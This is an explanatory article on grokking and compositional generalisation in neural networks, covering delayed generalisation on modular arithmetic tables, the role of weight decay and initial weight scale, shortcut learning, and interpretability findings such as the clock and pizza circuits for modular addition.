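# Grokking and compositional generalisation in neural networks: evidence that gradient training can find structure

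## Memorising, shortcuts and rules: what the experiments try to tell apart

Grokking is delayed learning in neural networks. A network that groks answers its training examples almost perfectly early on but fails on unseen examples, and starts to get those right only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned arithmetic tables. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, as when someone who knows the words "purple" and "walrus" understands "purple walrus" at first hearing. Both topics bear on whether ordinary training leaves a network with a store of examples, a shortcut that happens to work, or the structure that produced the examples.

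### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea has not changed since its origins: each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the inputs. The algorithm does this without anyone writing the solution into the network by hand. It compares the network's output with the right answer, measures the error as a number called the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient training because that direction comes from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

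Experimenters keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. At first, loss usually falls on both the training data and this held-out data. Later the network may begin to overfit, meaning that training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* notes that engineers typically stop training at that point, which helps explain why grokking went unnoticed for so long.

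Most of the networks in these experiments pick one answer from a fixed list. They give each possible answer a score, called its logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. In the standard form, set out in *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026), the probability of answer c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^z over all the answers, where z_c is the logit of c. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If there are five possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 3 while the others have 0, the right answer has a probability of 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If every logit doubles, the network still picks the same answer, but the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. So a network whose answers are already all correct can keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights.

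Weight decay, a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, works against that growth. The most common version adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of all the network's weights, λ is a number the experimenter chooses, and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the length of θ as a vector. (A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5.) Two networks can fit the training data equally well and have very different norms, and several explanations of grokking start from this fact.

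These experiments usually use a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or symbols. Each token is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, along with numbers that encode its position. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small network then processes the information they have moved. In "3 + 4 =", for example, attention heads can bring both operands to the position of the equals sign. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes every component as reading from a running total at its position, called the residual stream, and adding its own result. The last step converts this total into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

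### Three ways to fill in a table

Addition on a clock face with five hours, 0 to 4, wraps around, so 3 + 4 = 2. The full table has 25 entries. An experimenter shows a network 20 of them, picked at random, and keeps back the other five.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
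| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As in the experiments of Power and colleagues, the network receives each number as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 3 is larger than 2.

The network can fit the 20 visible entries by memorising them one at a time, but then it has to guess the blanks and gets about one in five right. If it instead learns the rule, adding and wrapping round, it fills every blank correctly. Because the table is symmetrical, it can also take a shortcut, storing the visible entries and filling each blank by copying its mirror image, such as 2 + 1 from 1 + 2. This gets four of the five blanks right and fails only on 2 + 2, which lies on the diagonal and has no mirror image to copy. Someone who saw only the score of 80 per cent might well conclude that the network had nearly learned to add. The shortcut is also easy for a transformer to learn because, as Power and colleagues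 point out, it can learn a symmetrical operation by ignoring the numbers that encode position.

Large networks can memorise their training data, just as toy ones can. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained image-recognition networks on photographs whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Their error rate on held-out images from a ten-class set was 90 per cent, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on both training and test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this contrast as a puzzle. A network that can store every example can fit its training data without learning a rule, so its capacity cannot explain why it sometimes learns one.

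Shortcuts are just as easy to produce. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location or pixel count. A network favours one solution over another because of its inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions that come with its design, training method and data.

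### Three grades of evidence

An in-distribution test uses unseen examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, like the five random blanks above. Success on it rules out pure memorising but not shortcuts, because the regularity that made a shortcut work in training is also present in the test. A low score may only mean that the experimenter stopped training too soon, as grokking shows.

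An out-of-distribution test uses examples of a kind that training left out. If the experimenter removes both 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 from training, the copying network has nothing to copy and can only guess. Tests of compositional generalisation are out-of-distribution tests, and so are tests of systematicity, the ability to apply a learned rule to every suitable item, including items never seen in that role. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous argument against neural networks on this property in 1988. Vegner and colleagues classify current tests using a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. On this scale, weak systematicity covers new combinations of words that each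 keep a position they held in training, while strong systematicity covers words in positions they never held in training.

Even a test of the strong sort rules out only the shortcuts that would fail it. Suppose the experimenter leaves out every sum that begins with 4, so that 4 appears in the training data only as the second number. The copying network still gets four of the five answers right on this seemingly demanding test of systematicity, because 0 + 4, 1 + 4, 2 + 4 and 3 + 4 are all in the training data.

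Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters and tested them on sequences absent from training. Some of the test sequences were equivalent to training sequences. For example, "sort the letters, then keep the most common" gives the same result as "keep the most common, then sort", so a network that has learned one as a single block can answer the other. Networks trained only on final answers reached roughly 80 per cent accuracy when the test sequences had such equivalents in the training set, but near zero when they had none. Networks also trained on the intermediate results did far better on new sequences of a familiar length, even without equivalents, so the failure comes from training only on final answers and not from transformers in general.

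Failure on an out-of-distribution test also needs careful interpretation. In COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, part of what had looked like a missing ability was trouble with the notation. Vegner and colleagues recount that a revised version removed irrelevant symbols from the answers and changed some other formatting without changing the meanings, and the same models then did much better on new sentence structures.

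Looking inside the network gives a third kind of evidence. Researchers propose a mechanism, such as a set of internal numbers that represents the subject of a sentence, then change those numbers and see whether the output changes as predicted. This intervention matters because finding a piece of information inside a network proves little. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which experimenters could read out a property that was only random noise in the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an intervention on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a direction inside the model that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, showing that the direction had a causal role in the output.

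*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions that give stronger evidence about structure than interventions on a single concept do. The researchers gave a language model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited its internal state to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Similar edits to the model GPT-OSS had the predicted effect about 90 per cent of the time across four domains.

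Even a confirmed mechanism may work only for combinations the network saw in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest how this could happen, using the example of word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. In its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place, and the arithmetic would fail for that word. Likewise, a network could have well-structured representations for every combination it saw in training and none for the rest. Vegner and colleagues report a related failure, in which a transformer's internal state contained the hidden variables of its task in readable form, but the transformer did not use them on out-of-distribution problems.

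### The dispute

Some researchers hold that gradient training finds structure that nobody built in. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks match people in compositionality when both are judged by the same standards. McCoy and colleagues conclude that systems designed without symbols learn to use symbolic structure on their own. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it is becoming untenable to claim that language models only exploit surface statistics, and grokking is among the first evidence they cite.

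The opposing view is that the apparent structure is pattern matching, which breaks down outside the training distribution. The experiments in *Faith and Fate* (2023) split multi-step problems into partial computations and counted how often each had appeared in the training data. Correct answers were more common when the partial computations had appeared often, which the paper takes as a sign of pattern matching. This is suggestive but hardly decisive, since a network that needs many examples to learn each step properly would produce the same correlation. The models tested are also now old. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that later systems still lack the systematic compositionality of people.

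"Pattern matching" was long a loose term of criticism. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined it in a way that experiments can test. In a clock table extended to sums of three numbers, if training shows that swapping 1 + 3 for 2 + 2 never changes the answer, a network that has seen 1 + 3 + 4 can answer 2 + 2 + 4 by substitution. The "coverage" of the training data is everything that such swaps can reach, and a pure pattern matcher should fail beyond it. In their experiments, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance however long training went on. This was inevitable because they had filled their tables at random, so no rule could supply the missing entries. More interestingly, inside coverage the networks came to group inputs that shared an intermediate result, much as a network that computed the sum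 in two steps would. So pattern matching, on this definition, can itself produce what looks like structure inside the network.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Griffiths and colleagues concede that capital letters or misspellings can still change a model's behaviour in piecemeal ways, and McCoy and colleagues accept the large literature on failures with new combinations. Beckmann and Queloz expect rules and crude heuristics to coexist within one model. The camps still disagree about how much a failure on unfamiliar examples should count against a mechanism that works on familiar ones, and how much of a model's success is due to training. Language models learn from text, code and mathematics that people produced with grammars and formal rules, and McCoy and colleagues allow that the structure these models find may depend on such data.

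Small artificial tasks avoid part of that difficulty because the experimenter knows exactly what the network has and has not seen. But they are also further removed from the systems people care about. The mathematician Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything today's networks do.

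## Training small networks on arithmetic tables

Most of what researchers know about when grokking happens comes from training small networks on larger versions of the five-hour table above.

### The first experiments

Power and colleagues made tables for a dozen operations. Most used arithmetic modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours and has an addition table of 9,409 entries. The rest used the group S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, whose basic operation is to do one reordering after another. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. It received each equation as five tokens, and only its prediction of the answer counted towards the loss.

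In the best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps (weight updates). Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on that half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Power and colleagues designed this run to show how late generalisation can begin, so they switched off weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps.

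Within a range of dataset sizes, training on less of the table delayed generalisation but left final accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas in most of machine learning less data worsens the final result. For S5, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. Fitting the training examples took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. The delay shrinks with more data, and for large training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rises almost together. The pronounced delays appeared near the smallest training set from which the network generalised at all in the time allowed. Grokking therefore occurs in a band of dataset sizes, whose lower edge later theorists call the critical dataset size.

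Weight decay had the largest effect of any change to the training method. On S5, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the alternatives. Shrinking the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had to fall within about a tenfold range.

Subtraction and division needed about the same share of the table because, once zero is left out, multiplying modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, and dividing amounts to subtracting them. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents 1 and 2, which gives 2³, or 3. For a network given only arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo 97 without zero is the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

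Gradient training does not always find a rule that can be written as a short formula. The network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, even with 95 per cent of the table in training, though longer training might have changed this. It did learn a stranger-looking operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even.

### Large initial weights

Ordinary training on photographs or text does not usually show such delays. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the difference to the size of the weights. A network starts from random weights, and the experimenter chooses their scale. Liu and colleagues propose that the solutions that work on held-out data lie at a moderate parameter norm, whereas a network can fit the training examples at any norm above that. A network that starts with large weights soon reaches a nearby setting that fits the training examples.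 There the loss is so close to zero that its gradient gives almost no push, and weight decay does most of the remaining work. It shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀ to w₀e^(−λt) after training time t, where λ is the strength of the decay. The network therefore reaches the moderate norm w_c at

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / λ.

Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. A network that starts below w_c should have no such wait at all.

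The first test was a toy problem in which one small network learned to reproduce the outputs of another from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual scale, the learning network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with a lot. At half the usual scale, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the delay before generalisation scaled as 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, over roughly a hundredfold range.

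Liu and colleagues had to use unusually few training examples and larger initial weights than normal to delay generalisation on other kinds of data. They trained one network on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and it fitted these long before its held-out accuracy rose. They trained another on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights at six times the usual scale. It fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. They trained a third to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with initial weights at three times the usual scale, and its held-out error dropped at around step 10,000. The delays on reviews and molecules disappeared when the initial weights were at the usual scale.

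Liu and colleagues suggest that arithmetic gives more dramatic delays because its symbols carry no information at the start. The pixels of a handwritten digit are already a decent representation, so a network can do fairly well on new images without learning a better one. In arithmetic, a network has to learn a good representation to do better than guessing, and with one it can score perfectly. They also nearly eliminated the delay by holding the norm of the addition network at 0.8 times its usual starting value, which made training and held-out accuracy rise almost together.

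Omnigrok is good evidence that an experimenter can produce or remove a delay by changing the scale of the weights, but it provides little evidence that delays are common in ordinary training. The survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola lists 19 works on modular addition, but Omnigrok is the only one it lists on film reviews or molecules. They also cite experiments in which networks grokked while a penalty pushed the norm of their weights upwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the norm has to fall for a network to grok.

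### Depth, design and weight decay

The early experiments varied many things at once. Manir and Rupa (2026) tried to separate the effects of these in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They compared a one-layer transformer with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers without attention, training each on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97.

Manir and Rupa's baseline, a two-layer MLP, fitted the training data by step 1,000 and passed 99 per cent accuracy on the held-out sums at step 33,000. Between those points, its held-out accuracy was 19.9 per cent, which they describe as near chance, although guessing among 97 answers would give about 1 per cent. The difference probably comes from the mirror-image shortcut from the five-hour table. The network first adds the embeddings of the two numbers together, so it gives the same answer for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, and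 about a fifth of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training data.

Two-layer MLPs grokked in four out of five runs, four-layer ones in none and eight-layer ones in three. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need features that stabilise training, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. But the eight-layer networks that had these features were also twice as wide. Four-layer networks without residual connections grokked in all five runs once they had double the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, so depth alone did not prevent grokking. In the four-layer runs that failed, the weight decay had kept the networks from fitting even the training data.

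The comparison of designs is just as unreliable. When each design used the weight decay that had looked best for it, the MLPs took an average of 26,800 steps to generalise after fitting the training data, and the transformers took 50,800. That is a ratio of 1.9, whereas the paper's abstract gives 1.1, from an earlier comparison with other settings. The transformers' average was the same both times, and only the MLPs had become faster. Both ratios are uncertain because there were only five runs per design and the transformers' standard deviation was nearly 39,000 steps.

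The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, mattered more, but its effect also depended on the other settings. In one configuration, networks with the smooth function GELU grokked 4.3 times as fast as networks with ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. In another, two of five ReLU networks grokked and no GELU network did. Two runs that differed only in activation function grokked after delays of 54,000 and 180,000 steps, but at nearly the same weight norm. This fits the account in Omnigrok, though the comparison includes only one run with each function.

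Weight decay had the clearest effect. For four-layer MLPs, Manir and Rupa found the following, with three runs at each value:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3, training data not fitted | – |

A small change from the best weight decay can make results much worse. The transformers, which used a different update rule, did best at a weight decay of 5, so the best value for one kind of training is a poor guide to the best value for another.

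Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tested more closely spaced values of weight decay, using 210 transformers trained on half of the same addition table. Few grokked below about 0.016, and nearly all did from 0.1 upwards. Between 0.1 and 2, the average time to grok fell from 1,090 passes through the training data to 83. At 10, the networks collapsed, and all their attention heads behaved identically. Three other network designs also had a lower threshold, at values between 0.014 and 0.051. Such thresholds depend partly on how long the networks are trained, since the division run of Power and colleagues generalised with no weight decay.

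The learning rate also matters. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 1,890 transformers trained on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. Over the middle of the range, the product of learning rate and weight decay was constant along the border between memorising and grokking, so doubling the learning rate made up for halving the weight decay.

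### How reliable and how common

Runs with identical settings can end differently because each uses a different random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. In the two-layer MLPs of Manir and Rupa, three seeds gave delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, a fourth gave 210,000, and a fifth never grokked in the time allowed. Generalisation also doesn't always last. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 passes through the data, and four of them lost the ability to generalise.

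Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, extended this work with a transformer of only 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. On addition modulo 10, the share of runs that Ootani counted as grokking was 20 per cent without weight decay, 27 per cent with weight decay of 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1. Ootani then repeated 300 runs with the same seeds and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence how it rounds them. This changed the outcome of 49 runs, though the total number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 outcomes in 100, but the total was 85 instead of 86. An early comparison, based on only a few runs, had misleadingly suggested that graphics processors suppress grokking.

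The network had already trained on ordinary text, and it memorised only slightly before it generalised, so few of the runs had much of a delay between the two. Ootani counted a run as grokking once its held-out accuracy reached 70 per cent. With 80 of the table's 100 entries in training, copying answers from mirror-image entries would alone score roughly 75 per cent. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent lowered the best success rate from 90 to 70 per cent. The finding about rounding holds at both thresholds, but some of the successful runs may have relied on shortcuts.

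In a follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights from scratch. At a weight decay of 0.01, ten of the 12 smallest networks grokked, but only one of the 12 largest did. At 0.1 and 0.3, all of them grokked. Ootani takes this to suggest that the earlier failures at high weight decay came from the pretrained starting point, but the new runs only tested values up to 0.3, and the failures had occurred at 1. In another test, five of the ten symbols stood for one number in first position and a different number in second. Seven of the 12 smallest networks succeeded, compared with two of the middle size and none of the largest.

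Small networks may not show a delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, with ten seeds for each size. The smaller networks that learned the task generalised at once, including some with room to memorise the whole training set. Only above a certain size did all ten runs show a delay. Larger networks memorise faster, and this threshold was near the size at which memorising random answers takes as long as learning to divide, though on average about a third below it. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried gave a delay with every seed. They counted a delay of even a single pass through the data, but one run without a delay was enough to rule a size out.

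Whether a network groks also depends on the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked, but none of its 15 runs on sparse parity did. In sparse parity, the network has to tell whether three particular bits in a longer string contain an odd number of ones. The networks learned this rule, but their training and held-out accuracy rose together. So long delays are easy to reproduce on modular arithmetic with suitable settings but uncommon elsewhere, and a network can learn a rule without one.

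### Which half of the table

The results on data so far all concern how much of it is used for training. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) kept the amount fixed and changed which entries were used. They repeated the standard experiment on addition modulo 97 with half the table in training, but always put a sum and its mirror image (a + b and b + a) either both in the training set or both in the held-out set. Held-out accuracy stayed low over ten seeds. Grokking gradually returned as they relaxed this condition until only about 70 per cent of the mirrored pairs stayed together.

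Part of the explanation is that a random half of the table contains about three quarters of the distinct sums, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum, while the half that Tian and colleagues used contains only half of them. They give a similar explanation, that an entry adds less new information when the network has already seen its mirror image. This cannot be the whole reason, because Manir and Rupa's training set held only about 36 per cent of the distinct sums and most of their networks grokked. However, those networks were MLPs with the symmetry built in, whereas a transformer has to learn it.

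The experiment also affects how to read the usual accuracy curves. Under a random split, half of the held-out sums have their mirror image in training, so a network can reach about 50 per cent accuracy just by copying those answers. Only accuracy above that level requires more than copying.

### One table, many procedures

A network that correctly fills in nearly every blank has done more than memorise or copy. In these experiments, this often happens long after the network has fitted its training examples, so gradient training can find a rule for the whole table even after memorising part of it. Accuracy alone does not show which rule the network uses. It could add modulo 97 by counting on from the first number, or by treating the numbers as angles and adding those, and both methods give the same 9,409 answers. Harder questions would not distinguish the methods, because the symbols have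 no meaning outside the table, which already contains every possible question.

Power and colleagues found a hint of structure in the weights of a network trained on modular addition. They plotted the output layer in two dimensions, with one point for each number, and drew a line from each number to the one 8 places later, wrapping around at the modulus. The lines traced out the circular order of the numbers, which was absent from the input.

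## Taking trained networks apart

The circle in that plot was a clue to how such a network adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the rest of the procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 113 for 40,000 passes through the data. It fitted those sums early and generalised after about 10,000 passes. They then searched its weights and internal activity for the circuit that did the adding. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation.

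### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. With modulus P, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns it takes to count from 0 up to P. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b.
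2. The attention heads and the MLP after them combine these four numbers into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo P. Scoring the answers takes only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. Adding the angles is harder because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do this, since it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on the input.

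Take modulus 7, with a = 5, b = 4 and a frequency of 1. Each number then sits about 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) belongs to the number 2, which is 9 modulo 7. The scores for all seven answers are:

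| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the best rival's to 0.40, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

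A larger modulus makes the extra frequencies much more useful. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so the softmax receives almost identical scores for the two. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

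### Evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies for modulus 113 had any real strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used just five of those, which they call the key frequencies. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these five explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across all sums and all possible answers.

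A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. Blocking the directions that carry the key frequencies to the output raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered an already tiny loss by 70 per cent. This made little practical difference, but it suggests that what they deleted was mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of each of 433 of the MLP's 512 units with a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. Loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. The formula thus correctly predicts which parts of the network matter.

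### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could follow its growth during training with two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly and move before a sudden change in accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are left in the logits, so it measures how well the circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely harm a network that has memorised its data.

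The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation the network still answers its training examples correctly, but it increasingly relies on the circuit to do so. This change shows up as a rise in excluded loss, while ordinary training and held-out loss stay almost flat. Held-out accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers because the circuit does the same job with smaller weights.

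Accuracy doesn't show the earlier progress because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 3 points ahead on an unseen sum, but leftovers from memorising add 5 points to a wrong answer. The network gets the sum wrong. If the leftovers shrink smoothly, the answer stays wrong until they drop below 3 points. Many unseen sums are in much the same position, so they become correct at around the same time.

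The network has therefore been building the circuit for about 8,000 passes by the time of the jump, rather than finding the rule at that moment. The process is not perfectly smooth, though. The weights shrink faster during cleanup than before it, and the embedding quickly concentrates on fewer frequencies. Calculating restricted loss also requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

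### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the "clock" and found that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In one, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, which prevents attention from doing the multiplication. The numbers still formed circles in the embedding, but the network averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

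The modulus 7 example shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction halfway between them. The midpoint between 6 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoints for 1 and 1 and for 0 and 2 lie in the opposite direction from the centre. All four are on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices holds a piece of topping. The side of the centre doesn't matter, so absolute values are enough, and ReLU units compute those easily.

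The score for answer c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. When the two numbers being added lie far apart on the circle, the first factor shrinks every score, so the right answer leads by less. At frequency 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 6 + 3 scores 0.22 and its nearest rival 0.14. At frequency 2, 6 and 3 are near neighbours and the right answer scores 0.90 again, so one circle can make up for low scores on another. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in their trained pizza network, which got 33 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles and 91 per cent with three. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

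Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. The first, distance irrelevance, is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The second compares how sensitive a score is to small changes in each of the two numbers' embeddings. The two sensitivities were nearly identical in the pizza network and clearly different in the clock network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes how the algorithms differ after attention. A clock adds the angles, which requires multiplication, and a pizza adds the two embeddings as vectors.

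Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal, and the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Networks trained on the same data can therefore learn different rules depending on fairly minor design choices.

Many networks used neither, or at least not cleanly. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer passed a test for circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the embedded numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later. These results fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the two-dimensional circle a robust regularity across studies of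 modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues as one of them. The test may explain part of the discrepancy, because it is strict enough that a slightly distorted circle can fail.

### Reorderings and other groups

Angles suit modular addition because it wraps round, but the elements of S5, the group of reorderings of five objects, can't be laid out on a circle in the same way, and the order in which two reorderings are combined matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that would cover both cases. It uses representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group. Multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

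According to their account, the network stores these matrices in its embeddings, multiplies the ones for a and b, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). The clock is therefore a special case in which each frequency corresponds to one representation.

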